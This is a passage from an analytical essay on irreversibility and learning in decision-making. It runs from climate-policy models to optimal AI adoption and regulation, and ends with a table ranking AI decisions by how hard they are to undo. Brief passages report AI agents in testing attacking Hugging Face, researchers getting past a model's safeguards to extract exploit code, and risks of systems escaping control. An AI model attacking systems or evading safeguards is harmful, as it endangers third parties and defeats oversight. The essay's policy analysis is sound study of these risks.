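where k is the cost of permanently eliminating one ton of yearly emissions, r the discount rate and δ the decay rate. The fraction γ/(γ − 1) is the same kind of multiple as in the theory of investment, and it rises with volatility. With the figures above, the threshold would be $16 if damage were certain never to change. At a volatility of 20 per cent it is $32, and at 40 per cent about $60.

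If the pollutant decays at 1 per cent a year instead of 2, the $32 threshold falls to about $27, so a longer-lived pollutant justifies action at a lower level of damage. Uncertainty still doubles the threshold, because the multiple doesn't depend on the decay rate, δ.

Greater uncertainty always means more delay in this model. Pindyck explains that adopting a policy commits society to lower emissions from then on, while waiting a little longer commits it only to a little more pollution. He concedes that treating every cost of a policy as sunk may be extreme. A carbon tax, for example, can be repealed, although people cannot recover the money they spent on insulation because of it.

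### Why expected learning can raise emissions

Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) had already described the tension between emitting too much and investing too much in equipment that proves useless. According to Pindyck, Kolstad found that faster learning calls for lower emissions now if the pollutant is permanent and prevention involves no sunk cost, but could call for either higher or lower emissions if part of the cost is sunk. Kolstad's numerical study of greenhouse gases, *Learning and Stock Effects in Environmental Regulation* (1996), found that the permanence of equipment lowered investment in cutting emissions, but the permanence of the gas did not raise it.

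Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, challenged even the claim that a lasting pollutant favours caution when prevention has no sunk cost. They showed that the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem does not determine whether learning should raise or lower present emissions. In the earlier quadratic example, learning raises them because people can cut back after bad news.

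With some figures added, the same example shows when they would run out of emissions to cut. Suppose that emissions c bring a benefit of 100c − c²/2 in each of two periods, that 90 per cent of the first period's emissions remain in the second, and that a stock C then does harm of θC²/2. After learning θ, society would want negative emissions only if

θ × 0.9c₁ > 100.

The left-hand side is the harm from adding one more unit to the stock left over from the first period. The right-hand side is the value of the first new unit of emissions. So the ban on negative emissions affects the decision only if the leftover stock is so large that even the first new unit would do more harm than it is worth.

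The table gives the best first-period emissions in three cases. Where removal is possible, the first unit removed costs 100 and each further unit costs more.

| Possible values of θ | Removal possible, no news | Removal possible, perfect news | No removal, no news | No removal, perfect news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2, equal chances | 39.1 | 55.1 | 39.1 | 55.1 |
| 0 (80%) or 10 (20%) | 26.0 | 72.9 | 26.0 | 38.2 |
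| 2 or 30, equal chances | 8.7 | 15.9 | 7.2 | 5.2 |

When θ is either 0 or 2, nobody would want negative emissions even after bad news, so banning them changes nothing and learning raises present emissions. When θ could be 10, the ban binds after bad news. The resulting irreversibility effect cuts the best level of present emissions from 73 to 38, which is still more than the 26 that is best without learning.

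Learning lowers emissions only in the last row, where a society that expected no news would plan to emit nothing in the second period. Good news would lead it to emit again, which would make the leftover stock more harmful at the margin, and bad news couldn't lead it to emit any less. In this model, learning never raises present emissions when the plan without news is to emit nothing in the second period.

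Ulph and Ulph also found a condition under which learning lowers emissions in a two-period model. But Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, report that when Ulph and Ulph simulated many periods, the condition no longer held and learning raised emissions. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) finds that the permanence of climate change adds an option value to early action as long as there is some chance that society will run into the constraint.

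### Does it matter how the model defines permanence?

Narain and Fisher thought these results depended partly on definitions. Kolstad counted equipment as sunk if it wore out slowly. But a durable machine may still be easy to sell or convert, so Narain and Fisher counted capital as irreversible only if nobody could turn it back into something to consume. Kolstad, like Ulph and Ulph, also counted the gas as irreversible whenever emissions could not be negative, even if natural decay would eventually remove it. Narain and Fisher also required that there be almost no decay. They cited a 1987 estimate that 13 to 18 per cent of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the atmosphere for several thousand years.

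With these definitions, their simulations gave a stronger irreversibility effect for the gas than for the equipment. The permanence of the gas raised investment in cutting emissions, while that of the equipment lowered it. These results are about permanence, so they don't refute Ulph and Ulph, who compared a society that learns with one that doesn't. In Narain and Fisher's theoretical model, nobody can act on new information, and irreversibility matters for the same reason as in the Hells Canyon model.

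Narain and Fisher also added a catastrophe that becomes more likely as the gas accumulates. Pindyck objected that a catastrophe of this kind only raises the effective discount rate. That is correct if its probability is fixed, and society might even emit more, since it has less of a future to save for. But if each ton makes the catastrophe more likely, cutting emissions reduces the risk. Narain and Fisher found that this growing risk strengthened the effect of a permanent stock and weakened the effect of permanent equipment.

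### When delay commits society to haste

So far, the sunk cost of prevention has been an argument for waiting. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, pointed out that slow-moving capital also makes catching up expensive, the risk of delay that the IPCC had raised in 1995.

In their model, the cost of cutting emissions in a given year is proportional to

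x² + D²A²,

where x is the fraction of emissions cut and A is how much that fraction has risen since the year before. D measures inertia in years. If D is 50, raising the cut by one percentage point in a year adds as much to that year's cost as maintaining a cut of 50 per cent. If D is 20, it adds only as much as maintaining a cut of 20 per cent. Most models of the time implied a D of about 20 years. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 50 was more realistic, because roads, buildings and the layout of cities shape energy use for decades.

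They then looked for the cheapest way to keep carbon dioxide below a ceiling of 450, 550 or 650 parts per million (ppm). If society knew from the start that the ceiling was 550, it should cut global emissions by 3 to 7 per cent by 2020, compared with a scenario of continued growth. If it thought all three ceilings equally likely and would learn the right one in 2020, it should cut them by 9 to 14 per cent. The average ceiling is 550 in both cases, but the cuts are larger under uncertainty because switching late to the strictest ceiling costs more than having cut emissions too much for the loosest one.

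Delay is expensive only if the ceiling is close. The table shows how much starting in 2020 instead of 1997 adds to total cost.

| Ceiling | Discount rate | Added cost if D is 20 years | Added cost if D is 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm | 3% | 25% | 70% |
| 450 ppm | 5% | 32% | 72% |
| 550 ppm | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| 550 ppm | 5% | 2% | 8% |

The paper's figures show that earlier learning justifies smaller cuts in the meantime, although many readers took its results as proof that expected learning calls for early action. The comparison between 3 to 7 per cent and 9 to 14 per cent is between a known ceiling and an unknown one. Isolating the effect of learning requires keeping the uncertainty and changing the date when the ceiling becomes known. With high inertia and a 3 per cent discount rate, the best cut by 2020 is 14 per cent if the ceiling becomes known in 2020 and 21 per cent if it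 becomes known in 2035. A society that never learned the ceiling would have to stay below 450 to be safe, which requires a cut of 24 per cent. Uncertainty about the ceiling, rather than the prospect of learning it, justifies cutting more than the 7 per cent that would be right for a known ceiling of 550.

The result also depends on assuming that the ceiling must never be exceeded, even slightly, whatever the cost of staying within it. Dumas (2004) describes the later shift from such ceilings to models that weigh the costs of cutting emissions against uncertain and possibly abrupt damage.

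Inertia still affects what a government should do while it waits. Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha Duong (1998) distinguish action from abatement. Because the system changes slowly, a government may have to act at once to make deep emissions cuts possible later, for example by changing the kinds of buildings and railways it plans, even if emissions hardly fall at first. Ha-Duong and colleagues expected early cuts to be worth still more if practice makes cutting emissions cheaper. Schwoon and Tol found that this doesn't necessarily follow in theory, and that inertia makes it even less certain whether the effect of practice raises or lowers the value of early cuts.

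### Tipping points and the price of carbon

Early climate models often found that learning made little difference to present policy, partly because of two common assumptions. The economist William Nordhaus's DICE model, which influenced much of this work, originally used logarithmic utility, for which the precautionary effect that Gollier and colleagues identified is zero. Its damages also rose smoothly with temperature. Webster showed that if past emissions barely change the harm from the next ton, there is little reason to adjust emissions now in anticipation of learning more later.

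A tipping point violates the second assumption. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, modelled a planner who doesn't know the temperature at which the climate will shift irreversibly. Each time the world warms a little without a shift, she learns that the threshold is higher. The possibility of tipping raised the optimal carbon tax, by an amount that grew over time, and lowered peak warming by up to 0.5°C. Lontzek, Cai, Judd and Lenton (2015) made the yearly probability of tipping depend on temperature, using the opinions of climate scientists. The risk raised the present carbon tax by about 50 per cent under cautious assumptions about the damage, and by more than 200 per cent if the shift was fast and severe. Cai and Lontzek later added economic shocks and found that the optimal carbon price varies greatly as events unfold.

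These increases measure the effect of a new danger, not of expected learning.

Learning does affect how the carbon price should change over time. In most models the price starts low and rises as the economy grows. Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, instead found a high price today that is expected to fall. They treated carbon in the air as an asset with a bad return and used recursive preferences. Early emissions cuts are valuable as insurance while much is still unknown, and that value declines as society learns and technology improves. Gerlagh and Liski (2018), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, found that the price should grow faster than the economy while warming is still too slight to reveal the long-run damage, and more slowly once warming starts to provide evidence. The two models make different assumptions about preferences and about how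 knowledge arrives, so neither path follows from uncertainty alone.

### What carbon removal changes

Gollier and colleagues doubted in 2000 that people would ever want negative emissions. In 2018 the IPCC reported that every scenario it had assessed for keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air. The constraint that emissions cannot be negative, which Ulph and Ulph found rarely binding, may therefore bind unless removal becomes available on a large scale.

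If it does, the earlier table shows how much could change. When θ is 2 or 30, a society that expects perfect news should emit 5.2 now if removal is impossible and 15.9 if it is possible, even though removing a unit costs more than any unit of emissions is worth. Compared with expecting no news, expecting perfect news lowers present emissions if removal is impossible and raises them if it is possible. A government that wrongly counts on removal will have emitted about three times as much as it should have.

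Removal can also lower the concentration of carbon dioxide without undoing all the damage from emissions. It can't bring back an extinct species, and an ice sheet that has begun to collapse may not recover when the concentration falls. The equipment is a sunk cost too, and a government that wants the option of removal has to pay for much of the research before it knows whether it will need the technology. Whether expected learning favours more or fewer emissions today therefore depends on how much removal will cost, which damage it can undo and how soon the evidence will come.

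## Does the knowledge come from waiting or from use?

In most of the models so far, the evidence arrives whether or not anyone takes the risky step (learning by waiting). Botanists can study a forest while it stands, and climate researchers would continue their work if emissions stopped. With other decisions, the evidence comes only from taking the step (learning by doing), so waiting loses its main advantage. For example, nobody can observe how a new drug affects a million patients until a million patients have taken it.

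### When development reveals the facts

Freeman (*The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, 1984) and Miller and Lad (*Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, 1984) raised a problem for the theory of Arrow, Fisher and Henry. If development itself produces the information, quasi-option value can favour some development.

The land example shows how. Developing the whole tract brings 10 at once and later either a gain of 40, with probability 0.6, or a loss of 50. Suppose that all these amounts are proportional to the area developed, and that the planner can find out which outcome to expect only by developing some of the land. A plot of 5 per cent is enough to tell her. As in the earlier case without news, preserving everything is worth 4 and developing everything is worth 14. If she develops the small plot first, she can expect

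0.05 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 50 = 23.5.

Preserving the whole tract, the best choice when the news came from research, is now the worst of the three. A trial is also the best choice for a planner who is pessimistic about development. With the odds swapped, the trial is worth 15, preserving everything is worth 0, and developing everything loses 4.

The trial does so well because a small plot is as informative as the whole tract, and because she can stop there. If she has to develop all of the land or none of it, the information comes too late to use. If she can also restore the land at a cost below 50, the information makes developing more valuable but adds nothing to the value of preserving, so learning favors developing, the opposite of Arrow and Fisher's result.

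People often can't learn much from a small plot. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, a government can change it cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have organised their work and towns around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. On this view, a technology may have to be used so widely before its harms become clear that society can no longer give it up.

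Two recent models of artificial intelligence differ on how fast to adopt it, largely because one assumes learning by waiting and the other learning by doing.

### If time alone brings the evidence

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology of quality Q_O or a new one of quality Q_N. The old technology improves at a yearly rate g_O and the new one at a faster rate g_N. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In that case, each sector i that uses it suffers damage of δᵢQ_N a year. Damage rises with quality because a more capable technology does more harm when misused.

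After a disaster, every sector using the new technology would go back to the old one if it could, but each has a probability η of being stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

Let μ be the probability that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident, and Bayes' rule gives

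dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

The number of sectors using the new technology does not appear in this equation. Acemoglu and Lensman left it out for simplicity, but they think this is reasonable because people can gradually recognise many possible misuses before the technology is widespread.

To derive the adoption rule, suppose sector i uses the new technology for one more short moment. It produces αQ_N instead of Q_O, where α measures how well the technology suits the sector. The danger is that the disaster strikes at that moment and the sector gets stuck, which has a probability of μλη per year. A sector that can go back has future output worth Q_O/(ρ − g_O), where ρ is the discount rate. A stuck sector has future output, after damage, worth (α − δᵢ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N), which is zero or negative because Acemoglu and Lensman first assume that damage is at least as large as output. The planner should therefore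 use the new technology only if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δᵢ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left-hand side is the gain from using the new technology now, and the right-hand side is the expected loss from getting stuck with it. The rule doesn't include anything further ahead because sectors can switch freely until a disaster happens, so using the technology today doesn't commit them to using it tomorrow. As the technology improves and μ falls, more sectors satisfy the rule, starting with those where the technology would do the least damage.

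Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of a disaster at 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to cover lesser harms. They assume that the average wait for a disaster is 20 years, that half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The two technologies start equally good, the old one improves by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Solving their equations for two growth rates of the new technology gives the share of sectors that should be using it, provided no disaster has happened.

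| Year | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Full adoption takes about 43 years in the first case and 59 in the second. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up because the planner's decision depends on the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage. Once the probability is low, it halves about every 14 years, and each halving roughly doubles the damage the planner can accept.

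### Why faster progress can slow adoption

The faster-improving technology is more productive, and in the table the first sectors adopt it after about 9 years instead of 18. But from about year 22 it has reached fewer sectors than the slower-improving technology, and it takes 16 years longer to reach them all.

Faster growth lowers optimal adoption because it raises the loss from being stuck with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows by 2.6 per cent a year for ever has a present value of 1/0.014, or about 71. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the present value is 1/0.002, or 500. Faster growth thus makes the worst outcome about seven times as bad, while the gain from adopting a little earlier rises much less. Acemoglu and Lensman add that most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little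 by comparison. As the technology's growth rate, g_N, approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero.

This happens only in sectors where the damage would exceed the new technology's output. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, society will want the technology in the long run even if the disaster happens, so faster progress is a reason to adopt it sooner.

The result also depends on stuck sectors staying stuck forever. If they could get out after 20 years, the losses of 71 and 500 would shrink to about 17 and 20. Full adoption would then take about 25 years for the slower-improving technology and 15 for the faster one. With the same probabilities and yearly damage, faster progress would now speed up adoption. A government applying the result would therefore need to know how long lock-in lasts as well as how likely it is.

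### Why firms adopt too early

A firm that adopts the new technology keeps the extra output but bears only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that bear the square root of the social damage, so a firm whose sector would suffer damage of 5 acts as if the damage were about 2.2. Firms follow the same rule as the planner but use this smaller figure. With the calibration above, every sector would be using the technology after about 31 or 40 years, instead of 43 or 59 under the planner.

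Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so a sector where society should be most careful might be among the first to adopt.

One remedy is a tax on using the technology before any disaster, set for each sector at the part of the expected loss that its firms ignore. If γᵢ is the damage a firm bears itself, the tax is

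μλη × (δᵢ − γᵢ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N).

In the most harmful sector, with the slower growth rate, this starts at about 99 per cent of what the sector would produce with the new technology, so it would work much like a ban. It rises as the technology becomes more capable and falls as people become more confident that there will be no disaster. In the long run it disappears only if λ is greater than g_N.

A regulator is unlikely to know the damages well enough to set a separate tax for every sector. A single tax can slow adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with low potential damage are free to adopt the technology and the others are barred from using it until a fixed date. They show that some sandbox of this kind is always better than leaving firms alone, and that combining it with a tax is better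 still. They compare the sandbox with the European Union's AI Act, which imposes stricter rules on uses it classes as high-risk.

### If the evidence comes only from use

In the slower-growth case, no sector should use the new technology for the first 18 years, yet the probability of a disaster falls from 20 to 9 per cent over that time. Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that conclusions about delay depend on assuming that people can learn about the risk without using the technology, and examines what happens when evidence of harm comes only from use.

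His model has two periods. Society first chooses a level of adoption x₁ between 0 and 1. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b. The technology is harmful with probability μ, in which case each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. If the technology is harmful, society finds out before the second period with probability x₁. Society therefore learns for certain whether the technology is harmful if it adopts fully, and learns nothing if it doesn't adopt at all.

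Let b be 1, d be 4 and the discount factor β be 0.9. Without learning, society should adopt only if 1 − 4μ is positive, which means that the probability of harm is below 25 per cent. If adoption is reversible, society can adopt fully and then stop if the technology proves harmful. That is worth

1 − 4μ + 0.9 × (1 − μ) = 1.9 − 4.9μ,

which is positive as long as μ is below about 39 per cent. Between 25 and 39 per cent, society should accept an expected loss in the first period in order to find out whether it can use the technology in the second.

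In general, the limit is (1 + β)b/(d + βb). Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit here to 61 per cent. That can't be right, because at a probability of 50 per cent his own payoff formula gives a loss of 0.55.

If adoption is irreversible, society can expand in the second period but not cut back. Suppose μ is 20 per cent. The first period brings 0.2x₁. In the second, the technology is harmless with probability 0.8 and brings 1. If it is harmful and nobody has noticed, which has probability 0.2(1 − x₁), society adopts it fully and loses 3. If it is harmful and society knows, which has probability 0.2x₁, it is stuck with x₁ and loses 3x₁. The total is

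0.2x₁ + 0.9 × [0.8 − 0.6(1 − x₁) − 0.6x₁²] = 0.18 + 0.74x₁ − 0.54x₁².

This is highest when x₁ is about 69 per cent. (The manuscript's printed formula gives 94 per cent, but it doesn't follow from the payoff.) The correct general formula is

x₁ = ½ + (b − μd)/[2βμ(d − b)],

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1 and adoption is worth more than doing without the technology.

The manuscript omits that last condition, so with these numbers it recommends some adoption up to a probability of about 33 per cent. The correct limit is about 29 per cent. At 30 per cent, for example, the formula gives an adoption level of 38 per cent, which is worth −0.07, while adopting nothing in either period is worth zero. The table shows how much society should adopt in the first period.

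| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Now suppose researchers can discover a harm without anyone using the technology, which Gans calls lab learning. With irreversible adoption and μ at 20 per cent, each unit of early adoption still brings 0.2, but it also causes an expected later loss of 0.54 times the probability that the researchers would have discovered the harm in time. If that probability is above 37 per cent, society should adopt nothing in the first period. With the same benefits, damage and beliefs, the best level of first-period adoption was 69 per cent when the evidence came from use.

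Gans summarises how learning changes early adoption, compared with adoption in a society that expects to learn nothing. A society is optimistic if it would adopt even without learning, and pessimistic if it would not.

| Source of evidence | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Laboratory | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

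In the abstract of the published version, Gans (2025) writes that learning by doing "generally favours acceleration", and more strongly if adoption may be reversible. The case for acceleration is much narrower for irreversible technologies. In the numerical example, learning from use speeds up their adoption only if the probability of harm is between 25 and 29 per cent. An optimistic society should still slow down, as Acemoglu and Lensman advise.

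### Which harms show up without use?

Gans accepts that laboratory testing works well for drugs, building materials and many other physical products, because they behave much the same after release. He thinks it works less well where the outcome depends on how people respond. For example, generative AI might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but it might also give them personal tuition. A short trial may not show how schools and students will eventually adapt. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary by Economic Policy, the journal that published Gans's work, adds the examples of job losses and harm from misinformation. It concludes that the argument for a pause depends on learning during it.

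That is a fair test of any proposed delay, but the case for learning from use needs a similar test. In Gans's model, full adoption always exposes a harm before the next decision. If it did so only half the time, because some harms take years to appear, the highest probability of harm at which society should adopt would fall from 39 to 30 per cent in the reversible case. If harms never appeared in time, it would return to 25 per cent, and there would be no reason to speed up adoption. Gans also focuses mainly on harms that society can survive and respond to, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Use would be a poor way to learn about harms that could destroy society.

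Gans also considers how governments could reduce the damage in advance, for example through better cybersecurity or support for people who lose their jobs. In the reversible case, this reduces what society gains from learning early, because there is less harm left to avoid. Governments could also fund several AI designs at once, so that there is another to switch to if the leading one proves harmful. Gans cites work by Kevin Bryan on nuclear power, where military needs determined which reactors became standard, at the expense of designs that might have been safer and more efficient. Funding alternatives partly relieves Collingridge's dilemma, because it makes a technology easier to replace later.

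### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Society often learns in both ways at once. Suppose that in the irreversible case, with μ at 20 per cent, laboratory research and use can each expose a harm independently. If research has no chance of finding the harm, the best first step is 69 per cent, as before. If research has a 25 per cent chance, the best first step is 58 per cent, and if it has a 50 per cent chance, 37 per cent. If research's chance of finding the harm is above about 69 per cent, society should wait for the research and adopt nothing in the first period.

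Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study how to regulate a firm that learns more about a technology as it scales up and as time passes. The technology is either good or bad for society. The firm chooses how far to scale it up at each date and can never scale it back down. The evidence from use and the evidence from time may interact. For example, a side effect might show up only after many people have used a product and several years have passed.

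The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator doesn't know what else the firm may have learned. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society, either because it escapes some of the harm or because it captures an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator could tax the firm, cap the scale of the technology, or combine the two in many ways. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best in the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however willing it is to take risks.

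The solution is a cap that changes over time. At each date, the regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she were scaling up the technology herself, using only the evidence available to her. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may not exceed it. As new evidence arrives, she may raise the cap faster or more slowly, or hold it where it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit because it restricts how much the firm can add in each period.

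In Gans's example, with μ at 20 per cent, the regulator would cap adoption at 69 per cent in the first period, then remove the cap if no harm had appeared and keep it if harm had appeared. A firm that bears only half the damage would like to adopt fully from the start, so the cap restrains it.

Their first theorem is that no other policy has a better worst case. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than the path she would choose herself, so no policy can guarantee more than the value of that path. Private knowledge never makes the outcome worse, because a better-informed firm changes the outcome only by staying below the cap. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any evidence that persuades it to hold back would also justify holding back for society's sake. In the example, a firm whose own tests show the technology to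 be harmful would lose 1 on each unit it adopted, so it adopts nothing, which saves society a loss of 3 on each unit.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to her policy. Other policies, including some with taxes or payments below the cap, can offer the same guarantee at the outset. But as the firm scales up and some possibilities are ruled out, the regulator would see a replacement that is never worse and sometimes better. If firms expect her to change the rules, they may adjust their behaviour in advance to influence the new ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when there are finitely many possible scales, the speed limit is the only policy that has the best guarantee and that she would never want to replace in this way. The speed limit already allows for new evidence, so unlike the fixed cap that Martimort and Guillouet studied, it doesn't have to bind future governments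 against their will.

The result also holds if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer, for instance through safety research or new laws. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a bad technology can become good over time, but this can happen more slowly when the technology is already widely used. The regulator then has a second reason to set a low cap early.

The theorems don't determine how high the cap should be. To set it, the regulator still needs a starting probability of harm and an idea of what she will learn at each scale and date, which Gans disputes with Acemoglu and Lensman. The argument also assumes that the firm is more willing to take risks than society is. A firm that feared lawsuits more than society feared the harm might hold back a useful technology, and a cap wouldn't encourage the firm to release it. The model has only one firm, so it doesn't cover rivals racing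 each other or moving to a country with no cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set such limits and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

They also comment on the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In June 2026 they judged the call premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. How much that record should reassure us again depends on how learning works. In Acemoglu and Lensman's calibration, three years without a disaster lower the probability of one only from 20 to about 18 per cent.

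### How much can a pilot teach?

A pilot is a limited commitment that a firm or government makes partly to learn, like the small plot in the land example. In an opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommended small-scale experiments with AI instead of a pause, so that harms come to light while they can still be limited. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must test it on a limited basis. After a test, she uses the results to decide whether the developer should release or withdraw it. They find that a tax equal to the expected harm can't achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe.

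Firms have their own reasons for running pilots. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares deploying AI now, running a pilot and waiting. Suppose that full deployment costs a firm 80 and that AI is worth 50 to it this year. Next year's AI will be worth either 50 or 150, with equal chances, but a system installed now would capture only a fifth of any improvement. Deploying now is worth 30. Waiting is worth 35, because the firm will deploy only if the technology has improved. A pilot costs 5 and teaches the firm enough to get a fifth more value from AI next year, so it is worth

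½ × (1.2 × 150 − 80) − 5 = 45.

If both of next year's values were 20 higher, deploying now would gain 4, waiting 10 and the pilot 14. Faster progress is again a reason to delay full commitment, this time because early systems go out of date, not because they are dangerous. But Tewari's firm learns how to make money from AI, and its pilot may reveal nothing about harm to other people.

How much a pilot reveals about harm depends on how quickly the evidence grows with scale. In the land example, 5 per cent of the tract was enough to settle the question. In Gans's model, 5 per cent adoption would expose a harmful technology only 5 per cent of the time. With irreversible adoption and μ at 20 per cent, starting at 5 per cent is worth only 0.22, compared with 0.18 for starting with nothing and 0.43 for starting at 69 per cent. A school that tries a chatbot in one class can see whether those pupils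 learn less, but not what will happen to exams or the teaching profession once every pupil in the country has one.

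## Which AI decisions are hard to undo?

A pilot is useful only if the people running it can stop afterwards, and some AI decisions are much easier to stop than others. A company can close access to a model on its servers within hours, but nobody can recall a model once the public has copies.

For each decision, it matters which option it removes, how quickly, what it would cost to restore that option, and what new information would make anyone want it back. The table ranks ten decisions from easiest to hardest to undo. The order is a judgement, especially in the lower half, where there is little evidence.

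| Decision or event | What people lose | How soon | Cost of restoring it | News that would make them want it back | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Money and computing time | Over months | The money is gone, but deleting the model is cheap | Tests that find dangerous abilities | Fair |
| Using it internally | Little, unless it affects outsiders | At once if it does | Low for the company, sometimes impossible for outsiders | Signs that it exceeds its instructions | Fair |
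| Offering it through servers | Control over what users have already done | From the first day | Low: closing access takes hours | A way round the safeguards | Good |
| Depending on AI | A workable alternative | Over years | Rises with use | Harm, or a supplier that fails | Thin |
| Losing human skills | People who can do or check the work | Months to decades | Retraining, while teachers remain | AI that proves unreliable | Thin |
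| Publishing a method | Control over who uses it | On publication | Impossible to meet | Misuse | Thin |
| Publishing weights | Control over who runs and alters the model | On publication | Impossible to meet | Misuse | Good on timing, thin on harm |
| A system spreading out of control | The ability to switch it off | Perhaps hours | Unknown | Almost any harm | Very thin |
| Permanent political lock-in | The ability to change rulers or laws | Perhaps years | Impossible by definition | Almost any change of mind | Speculative |
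| Extinction | Everything | Unknown | Impossible | Nobody would be there to hear it | Speculative |

The decisions ranked hardest to undo are not always the highest priorities. For example, publishing the weights of a weak, outdated model is permanent, but hardly anyone will ever want to reverse it.

### Training and internal use

Training a model takes few options away from anyone other than the developer, because the developer can still leave the model unused or delete it, as long as nobody has stolen a copy. OpenAI paused parts of its work on its Astra model in August 2026 because of concerns about cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It still began releasing the model on 3 September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

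However, training a model makes its later release more likely, even if the developer is careful. Suppose a model costs 100 to train and would earn 130, but would also do harm of 50, which the developer would have to pay for. A developer who knew this before training would expect to lose 20 and wouldn't start. If she found out about the harm only after training, the 100 would already be spent, and she would release the model because that would bring in 80 after paying for the harm.

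A company can stop using an unreleased model at any time, since no customer relies on it, but the model can do harm before then. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. If so, the systems being tested had weaker safeguards than the public products, and keeping a model unreleased isn't enough to contain it.

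### Withdrawing a model from customers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was cutting off every customer, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

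Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way round the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same code. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that this blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and customers got the model back the next day.

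The suspension lasted 19 days. The restored product was slightly worse because the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal.

By Anthropic's account, the alarm was almost groundless. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it reports that government testers also judged its safeguards very strong. Even if the alarm was false, customers lost access to one model for less than three weeks and could use the company's other models in the meantime. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the order could not have removed the copies, however serious the danger.

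Withdrawal doesn't undo anything users did with the model during its first three days. It also gets harder as the number of users grows. Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw. The episode shows that a company can withdraw a popular model quickly, but it is no evidence that one would choose to.

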